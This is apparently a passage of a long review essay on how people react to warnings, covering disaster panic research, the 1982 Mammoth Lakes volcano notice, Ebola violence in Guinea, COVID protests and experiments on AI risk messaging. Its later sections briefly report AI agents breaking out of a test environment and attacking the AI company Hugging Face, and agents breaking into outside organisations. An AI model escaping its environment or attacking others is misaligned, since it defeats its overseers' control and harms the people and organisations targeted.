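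Most listeners didn't believe either programme, so these cases provide little evidence about how people react to warnings they believe. A false alert in Hawaii in January 2018 is more useful because it came from the government. The state's emergency agency mistakenly told people by phone that a ballistic missile was on its way, and television showed people running from beaches. *Hawaii False Alarm Missile Attack Caused Panic — NOT!* (Holdeman, 2019) cites a study in which people mainly tried to find out from others what was going on.

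### Officials who fear panic

The belief that people will panic can do harm even if they hardly ever do. Clarke writes that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the utility's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the situation was, because they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". Mileti and Peek report that over ten times as many people left the area as officials had advised to leave, and that 83% of those who left cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason. By withholding information, the utility may well have led more people to leave when it was trying to prevent them from leaving. But people who drive to their relatives because they can't tell whom to believe are not panicking in either of Quarantelli's senses.

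Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, distinguish between elites who fear panic, elites who cause it and elites who panic themselves. They draw on their research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. The disaster sociologist Kathleen Tierney, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Elite panic*, describes "elite panic" more harshly. She includes fear of social disorder, fear of the poor and of immigrants, an obsession with looting, and a willingness to use deadly force.

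Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", which seems right. Their examples show that officials sometimes withhold information or overreact because they expect disorder. They don't show how often this happens, because cases where officials fear panic but issue the warning anyway are unlikely to be studied.

### What panic research leaves out

Hoarding is the most familiar exception. In March 2020 shoppers in many countries emptied the shelves of toilet paper. A household that buys extra because it expects others to do so is acting sensibly, but when many households do this, they create a shortage that none of them wanted. Bank runs work the same way, and Quarantelli explicitly leaves financial panics to economists. In September 2007 customers of Northern Rock, a British bank, queued for hours to withdraw their savings after hearing that it had asked the Bank of England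 for emergency support. The customers were orderly, but their withdrawals made the bank's position much worse.

People also sometimes flee in large numbers. In September 1994 several hundred thousand people left the Indian city of Surat within days of an outbreak of pneumonic plague. Leaving was a reasonable choice for each family, but it could have spread the disease across the country. If officials mean this kind of mass flight when they say "panic", their fear has a factual basis.

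The dispute is therefore partly about how to define panic. Researchers will find a good deal of it if they count any frightened rush, but almost none if they count only selfish and senseless flight. Aguirre (2025) was still discussing such difficulties in *Can We Agree on Panic?*, a review of evacuation studies.

A more serious limit is the range of disasters researchers have studied. Clarke admits that nobody has surveyed disasters as a whole, so there is no statistical evidence that panic is rare. Most of the field studies cover floods, earthquakes, tornadoes and fires, in which the danger passes within days and people can help the person next to them. A threat that may arrive in twenty years gives people no such chance to help each other. *Debunking the Panic Myth and What It Means for NEO Communication Strategies* (Karl, 2023) extends the findings to warnings of an asteroid impact. This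 extrapolation is plausible but untested, because no government has ever had to announce that a large asteroid will hit a populated region in eight years.

The evidence is good enough to reject fear of panic as a routine reason for not warning people about an approaching storm. The evidence is weaker for warnings given long before the event, when a run on a product or asset, or a search for someone to blame, is more likely than panic.

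### Fear needs a danger, anger needs a culprit

Psychologists who study how people appraise events associate fear with uncertainty and a lack of control, and anger with the belief that somebody caused a harm, could have avoided it and acted unfairly. In an experiment published in 2003, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,000 Americans, soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to tasks that brought out either fear or anger about terrorism. The frightened group gave higher estimates of future risks than the angry group and planned more precautions. If this applies to other hazards, a forecaster who makes people angry may leave them less worried about the danger.

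Sandman is best known for the formula "risk = hazard + outrage". *Hazard* is how much harm something is likely to do. *Outrage* covers the other features that upset people, for example that someone imposed the risk on them, that others benefit from it, or that the people in charge are secretive and don't listen. Sandman often says that the correlation between how much harm a risk does and how upset people get is only about 0.2. If so, the amount of harm accounts for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in how upset people are.

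The formula is better read as a claim than as a testable equation, because outrage has no unit and can't be added to a number of deaths. The claim is that unfairness and secrecy make people see more risk when the harm stays the same, and it has some experimental support. In experiments that Sandman and colleagues reported in 1993, people read invented news stories about a chemical spill. They saw more risk when the officials in the story were evasive and the residents outraged than when the officials were open and the residents calm. The formula is less useful for telling fear from anger, because Sandman's list of outrage factors includes dread as well as unfairness.

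Crisis researchers rely more on attribution theory, the psychologist Bernard Weiner's account of how people assign causes. In this theory, people get angry about a harm when they think someone could have controlled its cause. Timothy Coombs, a communication researcher, applied this to organisations in crisis. He expects the public to hold an organisation least responsible when it is itself a victim, as in a natural disaster, more responsible for an accident, and most responsible for a crisis it could have prevented. The more responsible the organisation seems, the more it should apologise and compensate instead of making excuses.

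The first half of the theory is well supported. A meta-analysis by Ma and Zhan (2016) found a strong link between how responsible people held an organisation for a crisis and how badly they thought of it. It found a much smaller benefit from using the response that Coombs recommends. Most of the studies asked people about companies in which they had no stake, so the theory is a better guide to whom people blame than to whether they will become violent.

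Coombs also had in mind organisations accused of causing harm. Geologists don't cause eruptions, so on this theory a volcano warning should not make people angry with them.

### Mammoth Lakes, 1982

Mammoth Lakes is a ski resort in eastern California, beside the Long Valley caldera, a huge crater left by an eruption about 760,000 years ago. Four earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more shook the area in May 1980, the month Mount St. Helens erupted. Scientists then found that part of the caldera floor was rising. In late May 1982 the USGS issued a "notice of potential volcanic hazard", the lowest of its three alert levels.

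In the U.S. Geological Survey's *Proceedings of Conference XL* (1987), Martha Blair, a consultant who studied the town's response, describes what happened. The scientists worded the notice cautiously and stressed how little they knew about whether, when or where an eruption would occur. But local officials first learned of the notice from a Los Angeles Times article just before the Memorial Day weekend, although the agency's procedures required it to inform them first. They could not read a substantial account of the evidence for another two weeks. Meanwhile, newspapers ran headlines about the threat, including one about a lava eruption that might be "brewing".

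Residents turned on the geologists, as Todd Balf describes in the Los Angeles Times article *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn’t erupt in 1982* (2022). Scientists found threatening messages in their cars. Hotels and restaurants put up signs telling geologists they were not welcome, and locals called the US Geological Survey the "United States Guessing Survey". The estate agent warned David Hill, who led the monitoring, about a bomb.

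Balf also repeats local claims that dozens of businesses closed, property sales fell by as much as half, and more than 2,000 people left over two years. It is doubtful how much of this the notice caused, because builders had put up too many flats and shops before 1982, the country was in recession, and the weather was bad the following winter. Blair concluded that the economic effect was short-lived and much smaller than people believed.

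Economists have since found losses in some parts of the local economy but not others. According to the abstract of *Earthquake and volcano hazard notices*, the warnings did not reduce the number of visitors, but they did affect investment, and homeowners thought their houses had lost value. *The Economic Effects of Volcanic Alerts* (2021) compares Long Valley and two other volcanic areas with Steamboat Springs, a Colorado ski town without a volcano, from 1974 to 2016. In its model, alerts lowered house prices. The Society for Risk Analysis' *The Potential Economic Impact of Volcano Alerts* (2021) describes the effects as short-term, with the largest at Long Valley in 1982–83 and 1991–97. Most likely, skiers kept coming while buyers and investors held back. If so, the people who lost money were owners, builders and estate agents, who were also among the loudest critics.

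The notice also had benefits. When another swarm of earthquakes struck in 1983, many residents got ready to leave and attended daily briefings. The authorities built a second road out of town within nine months, which Blair calls a "bureaucratic miracle". The road was built as an evacuation route and is signposted as the Mammoth Scenic Loop.

In 1984 the USGS replaced its three alert levels with one, and the notice lapsed. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth--at Least on Paper* reports that morale in the town rose and many residents thought the agency had reversed itself. USGS geophysicist Roy Bailey said that "the geology hasn't really changed". Blair pointed out that under the new rules the agency would presumably not have issued a warning in 1982. The new system made a similar early warning much less likely, though the town's anger did not necessarily cause the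 change.

### Who pays for the warning

Attribution theory can explain the anger at Mammoth Lakes if the harm people resented was the loss of business. The USGS controlled the notice, though not the volcano, and Blair observes that people saw the notice itself as the threat. She also thinks people tend to look for someone to blame when nobody gives them a clear way to respond. The bungled release made it easier to blame the USGS, because officials could complain about how they had heard the news without having to argue about the geology.

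After the BSE affair and the L'Aquila earthquake, bereaved families were angry with people who had reassured the public. In Mammoth Lakes, property owners were angry because they had lost money or feared that they would. In all of these cases, the angry people bore the consequences of somebody else's decision about what to say. Hill, for instance, worked in Menlo Park, on the other side of the mountains, and his savings did not depend on property prices in Mammoth Lakes.

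An early warning also hurts and helps different people at different times. A hotel owner knows this month that bookings are down, but the people a second road might save in an eruption decades later can't defend the geologists, because they don't know who they are. Early warnings that lower the value of something people own therefore tend to attract more organised opposition than support, even when they are worth issuing. If the harm occurs, the same critics may complain that nobody warned them forcefully enough.

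### Ebola in Guinea, 2014

The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013 and had infected more than 28,000 people by the end of 2015. In this case the danger was already present, and the people who warned about it faced much more serious hostility than rude signs.

*Historical Parallels, Ebola Virus Disease and Cholera* lists some of the attacks. On 5 April 2014, young men in the town of Macenta attacked an Ebola clinic, which had opened about a week earlier, and threatened at least fifty of its staff. The men said the disease did not exist or that outsiders were spreading it. On 29 August, a team sprayed disinfectant through the market in Nzérékoré, and crowds attacked the Ebola hospital and health workers, leaving 22 people wounded. In September, people in the village of Womey killed eight members of an outreach team.

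Health workers and officials responding to Ebola did things that people had reason to resent. According to *Marginalisation, Ebola and Health for All*, ambulances took patients away, and the authorities rarely told relatives where they had gone or whether they had died. Hundreds of people in quarantine lacked enough food and water. In Guinea, officials who had seldom shown interest in remote villages arrived to record who was friends with whom, which residents experienced as political surveillance. Early campaigns in the region had also told people that Ebola had no cure, which gave families little reason to hand over a sick relative. Witte's model of fear appeals would predict denial in response to such a frightening message with no remedy.

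*Between Securitisation and Neglect* describes violent clashes in Guinea's forest region after foreign medical teams arrived and the government restricted traditional burials. When a separate Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2014, the physician Jean-Jacques Muyembe sent local teams to arrange safe burials that followed custom. That outbreak ended within three months, after 66 cases. Congo also had long experience of the disease, so the burials may not be the only reason it ended quickly.

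Coercion can't fully explain the violence either. Sierra Leone confined its entire population to their homes for three days in September 2014, within days of the killings at Womey. People there had rioted and stoned vehicles earlier in the epidemic, but the continuing violence was in Guinea. *Comparison of social resistance to Ebola response in Sierra Leone and Guinea* attributes the difference to politics, not culture. Some of the same peoples live on both sides of the border, which makes a purely cultural explanation unlikely. If Guineans in the forest region already expected the state to harm them, a clinic run by strangers could seem to confirm that expectation.

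Prior distrust probably made the violence possible, and intrusive measures often set it off. The market in Nzérékoré is the clearest case, because the attack directly followed the spraying. In Liberia that August, residents of West Point, a slum in the capital, clashed with soldiers the day the government sealed it off. But the evidence consists of chronologies, interviews and comparisons between a few places, and no study could randomly assign villages to polite or heavy-handed teams.

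Most people may support the response even where attacks occur. *Social resistance drives persistent transmission of Ebola virus disease* (Claude, Underschultz and Hawkes, 2019) drew on group discussions and questionnaires from a later epidemic in eastern Congo. Participants were generally cooperative and appreciative of the Ebola teams, but they also described aggressive resistance they had witnessed.

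### COVID-19 protests

The timing of the COVID-19 protests suggests that people were mostly reacting to restrictions. By January 2021 the Dutch had been hearing alarming news about the virus for almost a year. On 23 January the government introduced the country's first curfew since the Second World War. Riots began that weekend and continued for several nights, and in the town of Urk rioters burned down a coronavirus test centre. In Michigan, thousands of drivers jammed the streets around the state capitol in April 2020, days after the governor had tightened her stay-at-home order. In China, large protests against lockdowns followed a fire in November 2022 that killed ten people in Urumqi, where many believed that COVID barriers had hindered the victims' escape.

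Other people protested because their government was doing too little. In March 2020 Brazilians banged pots at their windows night after night to protest against President Jair Bolsonaro, who had played down the virus. They evidently believed the warnings and were angry that he did not.

In *Resisting Lockdown* (2022), Wood, Reinhardt and colleagues found that stricter COVID-19 measures were correlated with more social unrest. The measures may not have caused the unrest, because governments usually impose restrictions when infections are rising, which is also when officials issue their most frightening warnings and when people lose jobs and relatives. Comparing regions that heard the same national warnings but closed their shops on different dates would better test whether the restrictions themselves led to unrest.

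Even a warning that people don't believe can contribute to unrest if a government uses it to justify a restriction. A curfew that seems a sad necessity to people who accept the warning may look like an abuse of power to those who reject it. Many protesters in Europe and the United States thought that officials were exaggerating the danger.

### Climate distress and betrayal

Young people have heard warnings about climate change all their lives, and few have seen governments respond on the scale that scientists recommend. In 2021 Hickman, Marks and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil and the UK. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. More than half felt angry, and 58% agreed that their government was betraying them or future generations.

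Respondents who were more distressed also tended to think that their government was failing and to feel more betrayed. Hickman and colleagues suggest that government inaction adds to the distress. Distressed people may also judge governments more harshly, or people who follow the news closely may feel both more distressed and more betrayed. The word "betraying" came from the questionnaire, and some people who agreed with it might never have used it themselves. Nearly everyone in the survey had heard the warnings, so there was no unwarned group for comparison.

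Anger about climate change is more closely linked to protest than other feelings about it are. In an Australian survey, Stanley, Hogg and colleagues (2021) found that people who felt angrier about climate change reported more activism and better mental health, while those who felt more anxious or depressed about it reported lower wellbeing. Gregersen, Andersen and Tvinnereim (2023) surveyed about 2,000 Norwegian adults and found that anger had the strongest link with climate activism of the emotions they measured. Many of the angry respondents mentioned things that people did or failed to do, which fits the theory that people get angry when they have someone to blame. But joining a movement can also make people angrier, because members often discuss who is to blame, and a survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

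The feeling of betrayal probably comes from the warning and the inaction after it together. A government can't betray anyone by ignoring a danger that nobody knew about. Once scientists have warned the government, doing nothing becomes a choice, and a harm that might have seemed like a natural disaster starts to look like one the government could have prevented. Lagnado and Channon (2008) found in experiments that people blamed someone more for a bad outcome when it was foreseeable. An early warning may therefore increase later anger but direct it at whoever failed to act rather than at the forecaster.

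The climate surveys cannot separate the two. Researchers could do so by describing the same flood to randomly chosen groups and varying whether scientists had warned of it and whether the government had prepared. If warnings raise anger only by making inaction blameworthy, a warning should cause much more anger when the government did nothing and hardly any more when it had prepared properly.

### Do warnings alone cause unrest?

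The episodes below partly support the view that unrest follows deception, imposed burdens and inaction, and that a candid warning is harmless in itself.

| Episode | What the warning brought with it | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Parkfield, 1985–1993 | Advice, and local worries about the economy | Complaints and voluntary preparation |
| Nankai Trough, August 2024 | Advice, and some changed travel plans | Mostly quick checks of supplies |
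| Mammoth Lakes, 1982 | Lower investment and house values | Ridicule and threats against scientists |
| Guinea, 2014 | Removal of patients, burial rules, spraying | Attacks on clinics, eight outreach workers killed |
| Netherlands, January 2021 | A night curfew | Several nights of riots |

Warnings that left people free to decide for themselves caused little trouble, even when the predicted earthquake did not come. In the tornado surveys by Lim and colleagues, anger did not rise significantly after false alarms either. Violence broke out where officials entered homes, took away relatives or kept people indoors. Mammoth Lakes is the main exception. The USGS forced nobody to act and was open about its uncertainty, yet its staff received threats because many people believed the notice was ruining them. A warning alone can therefore cause serious anger if it threatens people's livelihoods.

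Public anger seems to have turned violent faster over restrictions than over deception or inaction, perhaps because people can defy a curfew the night it begins. The false reassurances about BSE led to distrust and a public inquiry, but not to riots. Anger about climate inaction has mostly taken the form of marches, school strikes and lawsuits.

These five episodes can't show whether imposing burdens on people causes unrest, because they differ in many other ways. Guinea, unlike Parkfield, had a history of distrust and a deadly disease in its villages. Researchers can't test the link experimentally either, because deliberately provoking unrest would be unethical. The evidence is mainly timing, and it is most convincing in cases like Nzérékoré and Urk, where violence began within hours of the measure and long after people had first heard of the danger.

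## What experiments with warnings about AI have found

Since 2024, several teams of researchers have randomly assigned people to read different things about AI. Those who read a warning usually saw somewhat more risk afterwards, and in one large experiment more of them wanted politicians to intervene. There is little evidence that the warnings led people to do anything themselves. Almost none of the teams asked about anger, so their work is of little use for judging whether AI warnings could provoke the hostility that geologists faced at Mammoth Lakes.

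### Job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060

Menon and Zhang's March 2024 experiment is the clearest test of what a date adds to a warning about AI. Its 2,440 US adults read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace people in jobs from software engineering to nursing. The warning included one of the three arrival dates, except in the control group, which saw no date. Participants then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

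*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) found that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss from technology or support for any of these policies, according to its abstract. Taken together, the three groups that read a date were more concerned about such job loss than the control group, but their policy views were no different. A later UC Merced press article says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract and with the article's own report that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss.

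ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry about losing a job within the next decade than the 2026 forecast did, even though a forecast for 2060 gives no reason to worry about the years before 2034. Menon and Zhang suspect that people found the distant date more believable. A nurse who read in March 2024 that AI could replace her by 2026 might have looked around the ward, concluded that the experts were exaggerating, and dismissed the rest of the text too.

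This explanation is plausible, but Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts. Chance could also have produced the result. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had some 610 people, and the experiment would often have missed a difference between two groups smaller than about *d* = 0.16. When several effects are near that limit, chance partly determines which are statistically significant. The result is therefore weak evidence that distant dates frighten people more, and somewhat better evidence that near dates don't frighten them much more.

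Missouri homeowners responded to Browning's predicted earthquake date by buying insurance. A worker who reads that AI will take her job in two years has nothing similar to buy, which may be one reason the nearer dates had so little effect.

The experiment also predates the more capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026 and the incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average US worker now sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. A forecast of job losses in two years might sound more credible to workers now than it did in 2024, but it would also add less to what they already believe. The effect of repeating the experiment today is therefore hard to guess.

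### Headlines about extinction

Some critics argue that warnings of existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons recruited through an online platform.

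In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, one group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

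The existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of present harms were inconsistent:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

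Only the +0.18 remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The −0.42 would support the critics and narrowly missed significance, but it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. People in that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

So the headlines probably don't make individuals care less about present harms. But participants could rate every danger as high, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection and notes that the experiments don't show how the headlines affect agenda-setting, funding or regulators' attention.

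*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The team argue that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. These explanations are reasonable, but a ranking of messages isn't enough to establish which of them is right, or that warnings of extinction have no effect. Most of the team work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they had a practical reason to look for the most effective message.

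The firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026, shortly after AI agents from OpenAI had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Conservative and liberal men and women gave their reactions to messages as they heard them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends beginning with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face attack, and finally turning to future catastrophe. This advice is more recent than any of the experiments, but focus groups are small and have no control group, so they are better for finding a promising message than for measuring its effect.

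### A warning with a policy attached

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether a warning about AI mobilises people. In October and early November 2024, the researchers assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or none. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the balanced one, the politician said the future was uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy.

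In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
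| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The claim in the paper's subtitle, that politicizing AI reduces mobilisation, holds only for the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, the one closest to a warning, made more people want the government to act but did not change their willingness to sign. That wish was also rather vague, because all three statements, even the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts.

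Answers about petitions warrant some scepticism, since nearly 43% of all participants said they would sign one but only about 3% did when they got a link at the end of the survey. Many may have lost interest by then or been unwilling to sign a public petition.

The effects on policy views didn't last. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later and found no difference between the groups in their demand for intervention. By then, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had collapsed, so people had heard a lot of other political news. A smaller sample is also more likely to miss a small effect. Still, people hear real warnings alongside other news too, and a single statement evidently has little lasting effect.

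Every statement in the experiment included a promised policy, so we can't tell how much of the 6.7 points came from the prediction of job losses and how much from the promise to protect workers. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of stating uncertainty. People who read the balanced statement were less willing to sign a petition, but it differed from the pessimistic statement in its predictions and promises as well as in calling the future uncertain. Participants also had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they probably read it more carefully than they would read a politician's speech.

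### Job losses and trust in democracy

Warnings could also make people distrust the political system. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) began with survey data on 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought that AI replaced more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after adjusting for their politics, social background and attitudes to technology. The data are from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, so Europeans leaned only slightly towards the pessimistic view.

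Granulo and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments, with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the United States. Half the participants read about a future in which AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, and half about one in which it creates more. Those who read about job losses reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with future AI developments. The preprint had relied on one experiment with 400 Americans, so the finding has now held up in larger samples and a second country.

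This study seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing whether a warning about AI causes distrust, but it has a serious flaw. It had no neutral group, so we don't know whether the prospect of job losses lowered trust or the prospect of new jobs raised it. If the second effect explains most of the difference, ordinary warnings would damage trust less than the paper's title implies.

ScienceBlog describes the effect as "very large", which would be surprising for a short text. Fear appeals have an average effect of *d* = 0.29, and the dated forecasts in Menon and Zhang's experiment had almost no effect. Participants in the study ScienceBlog describes may have been predicting how they would feel if the future they had read about came true, rather than reporting a change in their current views. A worker may expect to lose trust in a government that lets AI take her job, but still trust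 it as much as before when she answers the survey.

The results also differ from those of Battiston and colleagues, who found that the optimistic statement made people less willing to sign a petition. In this experiment, the pessimistic scenario made people less willing to engage. This may be because the invented politician promised to protect workers, so readers learned about both a danger and a response. People who read only that AI will eliminate jobs may see no point in taking part. That would fit Witte's model of fear appeals, but the results could also differ because the two teams asked different questions and used different comparison groups. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests that messages could stress that democratic choices will shape AI's future. An experiment could test this by adding such a sentence to the job-loss scenario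 for half the readers.

Distrust of democracy is different from distrust of the person who gives the warning. It can also show up as apathy, and the participants in these experiments seemed more inclined to withdraw from politics than to rebel.

### A talk at Harvard and a packet of articles

Most experiments use texts that take a few minutes to read. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied the effect of an hour of argument. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions.

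Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who completed both surveys.

The median answer rose by one of the seven ranges offered, from "40–60%" to "60–80%", but 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times. With each range counted at its midpoint, the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

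People who choose to attend an evening talk with that title are also unusual. This audience already put the risk at 50%. The median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, though the question, while similar, did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. Only about half of the 180 or so people in the room completed both surveys, and those who did may have been the most interested. Without a control group, we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice or sitting in a room where people seemed worried. The speaker co-wrote the study.

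One result suggests that the arguments mattered. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Simply being asked the question twice is unlikely to have affected newcomers so much more than experts, though newcomers might be more sensitive to the mood of the room. Nobody asked the audience again weeks later, so we don't know whether the change lasted.

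Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI as thinking and deciding changes how people perceive it, and found little or no effect. In a smaller part of the study, they gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about catastrophic risks, which they called "Doomsday". This part avoided self-selection because the participants had signed up for a paid study on perceptions of technology, and the researchers assigned them to the packet at random.

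Readers of the packet came to see AI's effect on society as less positive. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not. Readers also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, but this result is less secure because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. As in the Harvard study, Hou and colleagues compared readers only with their own earlier answers.

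Participants also read about harms involving AI, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked how responsible the user, the developer and the AI system were. The Doomsday packet did not appear to shift any responsibility onto developers. This is mildly reassuring for AI companies, but how people assign responsibility for an error about opening hours is a poor guide to whom they would blame for a catastrophe.

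### What nobody has tested

For most features of a warning about AI, the closest randomised test concerns a milder danger or changes several things at once.

| Feature | Closest test | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, which corrects people's beliefs about the risk that automation poses to their own job | A 1%, 10% or 50% chance of catastrophe in otherwise identical warnings |
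| Date | Menon and Zhang, on job losses | A date for a catastrophe, or people's reaction once a date has passed |
| Messenger | None with a warning of catastrophe | The same warning of catastrophe from a company head, an independent scientist or a campaigner |
| Remedy | Battiston and colleagues, on job losses | The same warning with and without something to do |
| Stated uncertainty | The balanced statement used by Battiston and colleagues | A range or an admission of weak evidence, with everything else the same |

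Who gives the warning may matter more for AI than for volcanoes. When the head of an AI company says the technology could kill people, listeners may see the admission as honest, suspect it is meant to advertise how powerful the product is, or ask why the speaker keeps building it. A scientist who gave the same warning would raise different suspicions, or none. An experiment could tell these reactions apart if it varied only the speaker's name and job, and asked listeners separately how competent and honest they found the speaker and how angry they felt.

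The largest gap in this research concerns anger. No published randomised experiment appears to have measured whether a warning about AI makes people angry with the forecaster, the companies or the government, or more willing to support violence against any of them. Battiston and colleagues asked in their follow-up how people felt about the petitions, and people associated the balanced petition with anger and fear less than the others. But these answers are opinions about petitions and do not show whether a warning made anyone angry.

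Support for violence would be hard to measure even if researchers asked about it. Suppose that 0.5% of people really support attacks on AI companies and another 2% choose that answer carelessly. Measured support would then be about 2.5%, most of it error. If a warning doubled real support, the measured figure would rise only to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, researchers would need about 17,000 people in each group, far more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments.

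## How the public reacted to the AI warnings of 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, warnings that AI could kill everyone spread from technology circles to late-night television, Bible study groups and Congress within about a week. Polls that month found that most Americans were worried about AI and favoured slowing its development. But pollsters had asked only a few of these questions in the same words before the warnings, and the answers to those show a rise in worry over several years more clearly than a jump in September.

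### A forecast about first jobs

In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He specified the harm, its size and its timing, but said only that it "could" happen, without giving a probability. His forecast also made clear who was likely to be harmed, people in or about to start their first office job, which warnings of distant catastrophe seldom do.

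In a later survey by researchers at King's College London, nearly six in ten British people agreed with this forecast, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. In the same survey, 57% thought AI would lead to widespread unemployment, and half thought its impact would be worse than a normal recession. We can't tell how many people believed the forecast because of Amodei, since a single survey can't show what they thought before he spoke, and respondents tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them.

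University students were more optimistic than the general public, even though they will soon be applying for the jobs threatened in the forecast. Among students, 43% thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public. Students may be more optimistic because they get more use out of the technology. The forecast's five-year deadline may have had little effect on worry, since nearer dates made little difference in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

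### Two posts in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years training models there and at OpenAI. In his announcement on X, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what their builders intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

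| | Amodei, 2025 | Coxon, September 2026 | Hubinger, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Everyone dies | Everyone dies |
| Probability | "Could" | "Could" | More than 10% |
| Period | Within five years | By the end of the decade | Within a decade |

Readers could easily confuse the dates. Coxon's announcement pointed to about 2030 and Hubinger's reply to 2036. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon then told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. The statements are consistent, because people could lose control of AI years before it killed anyone. But critics can pick the earliest date and declare the warning false when that date passes.

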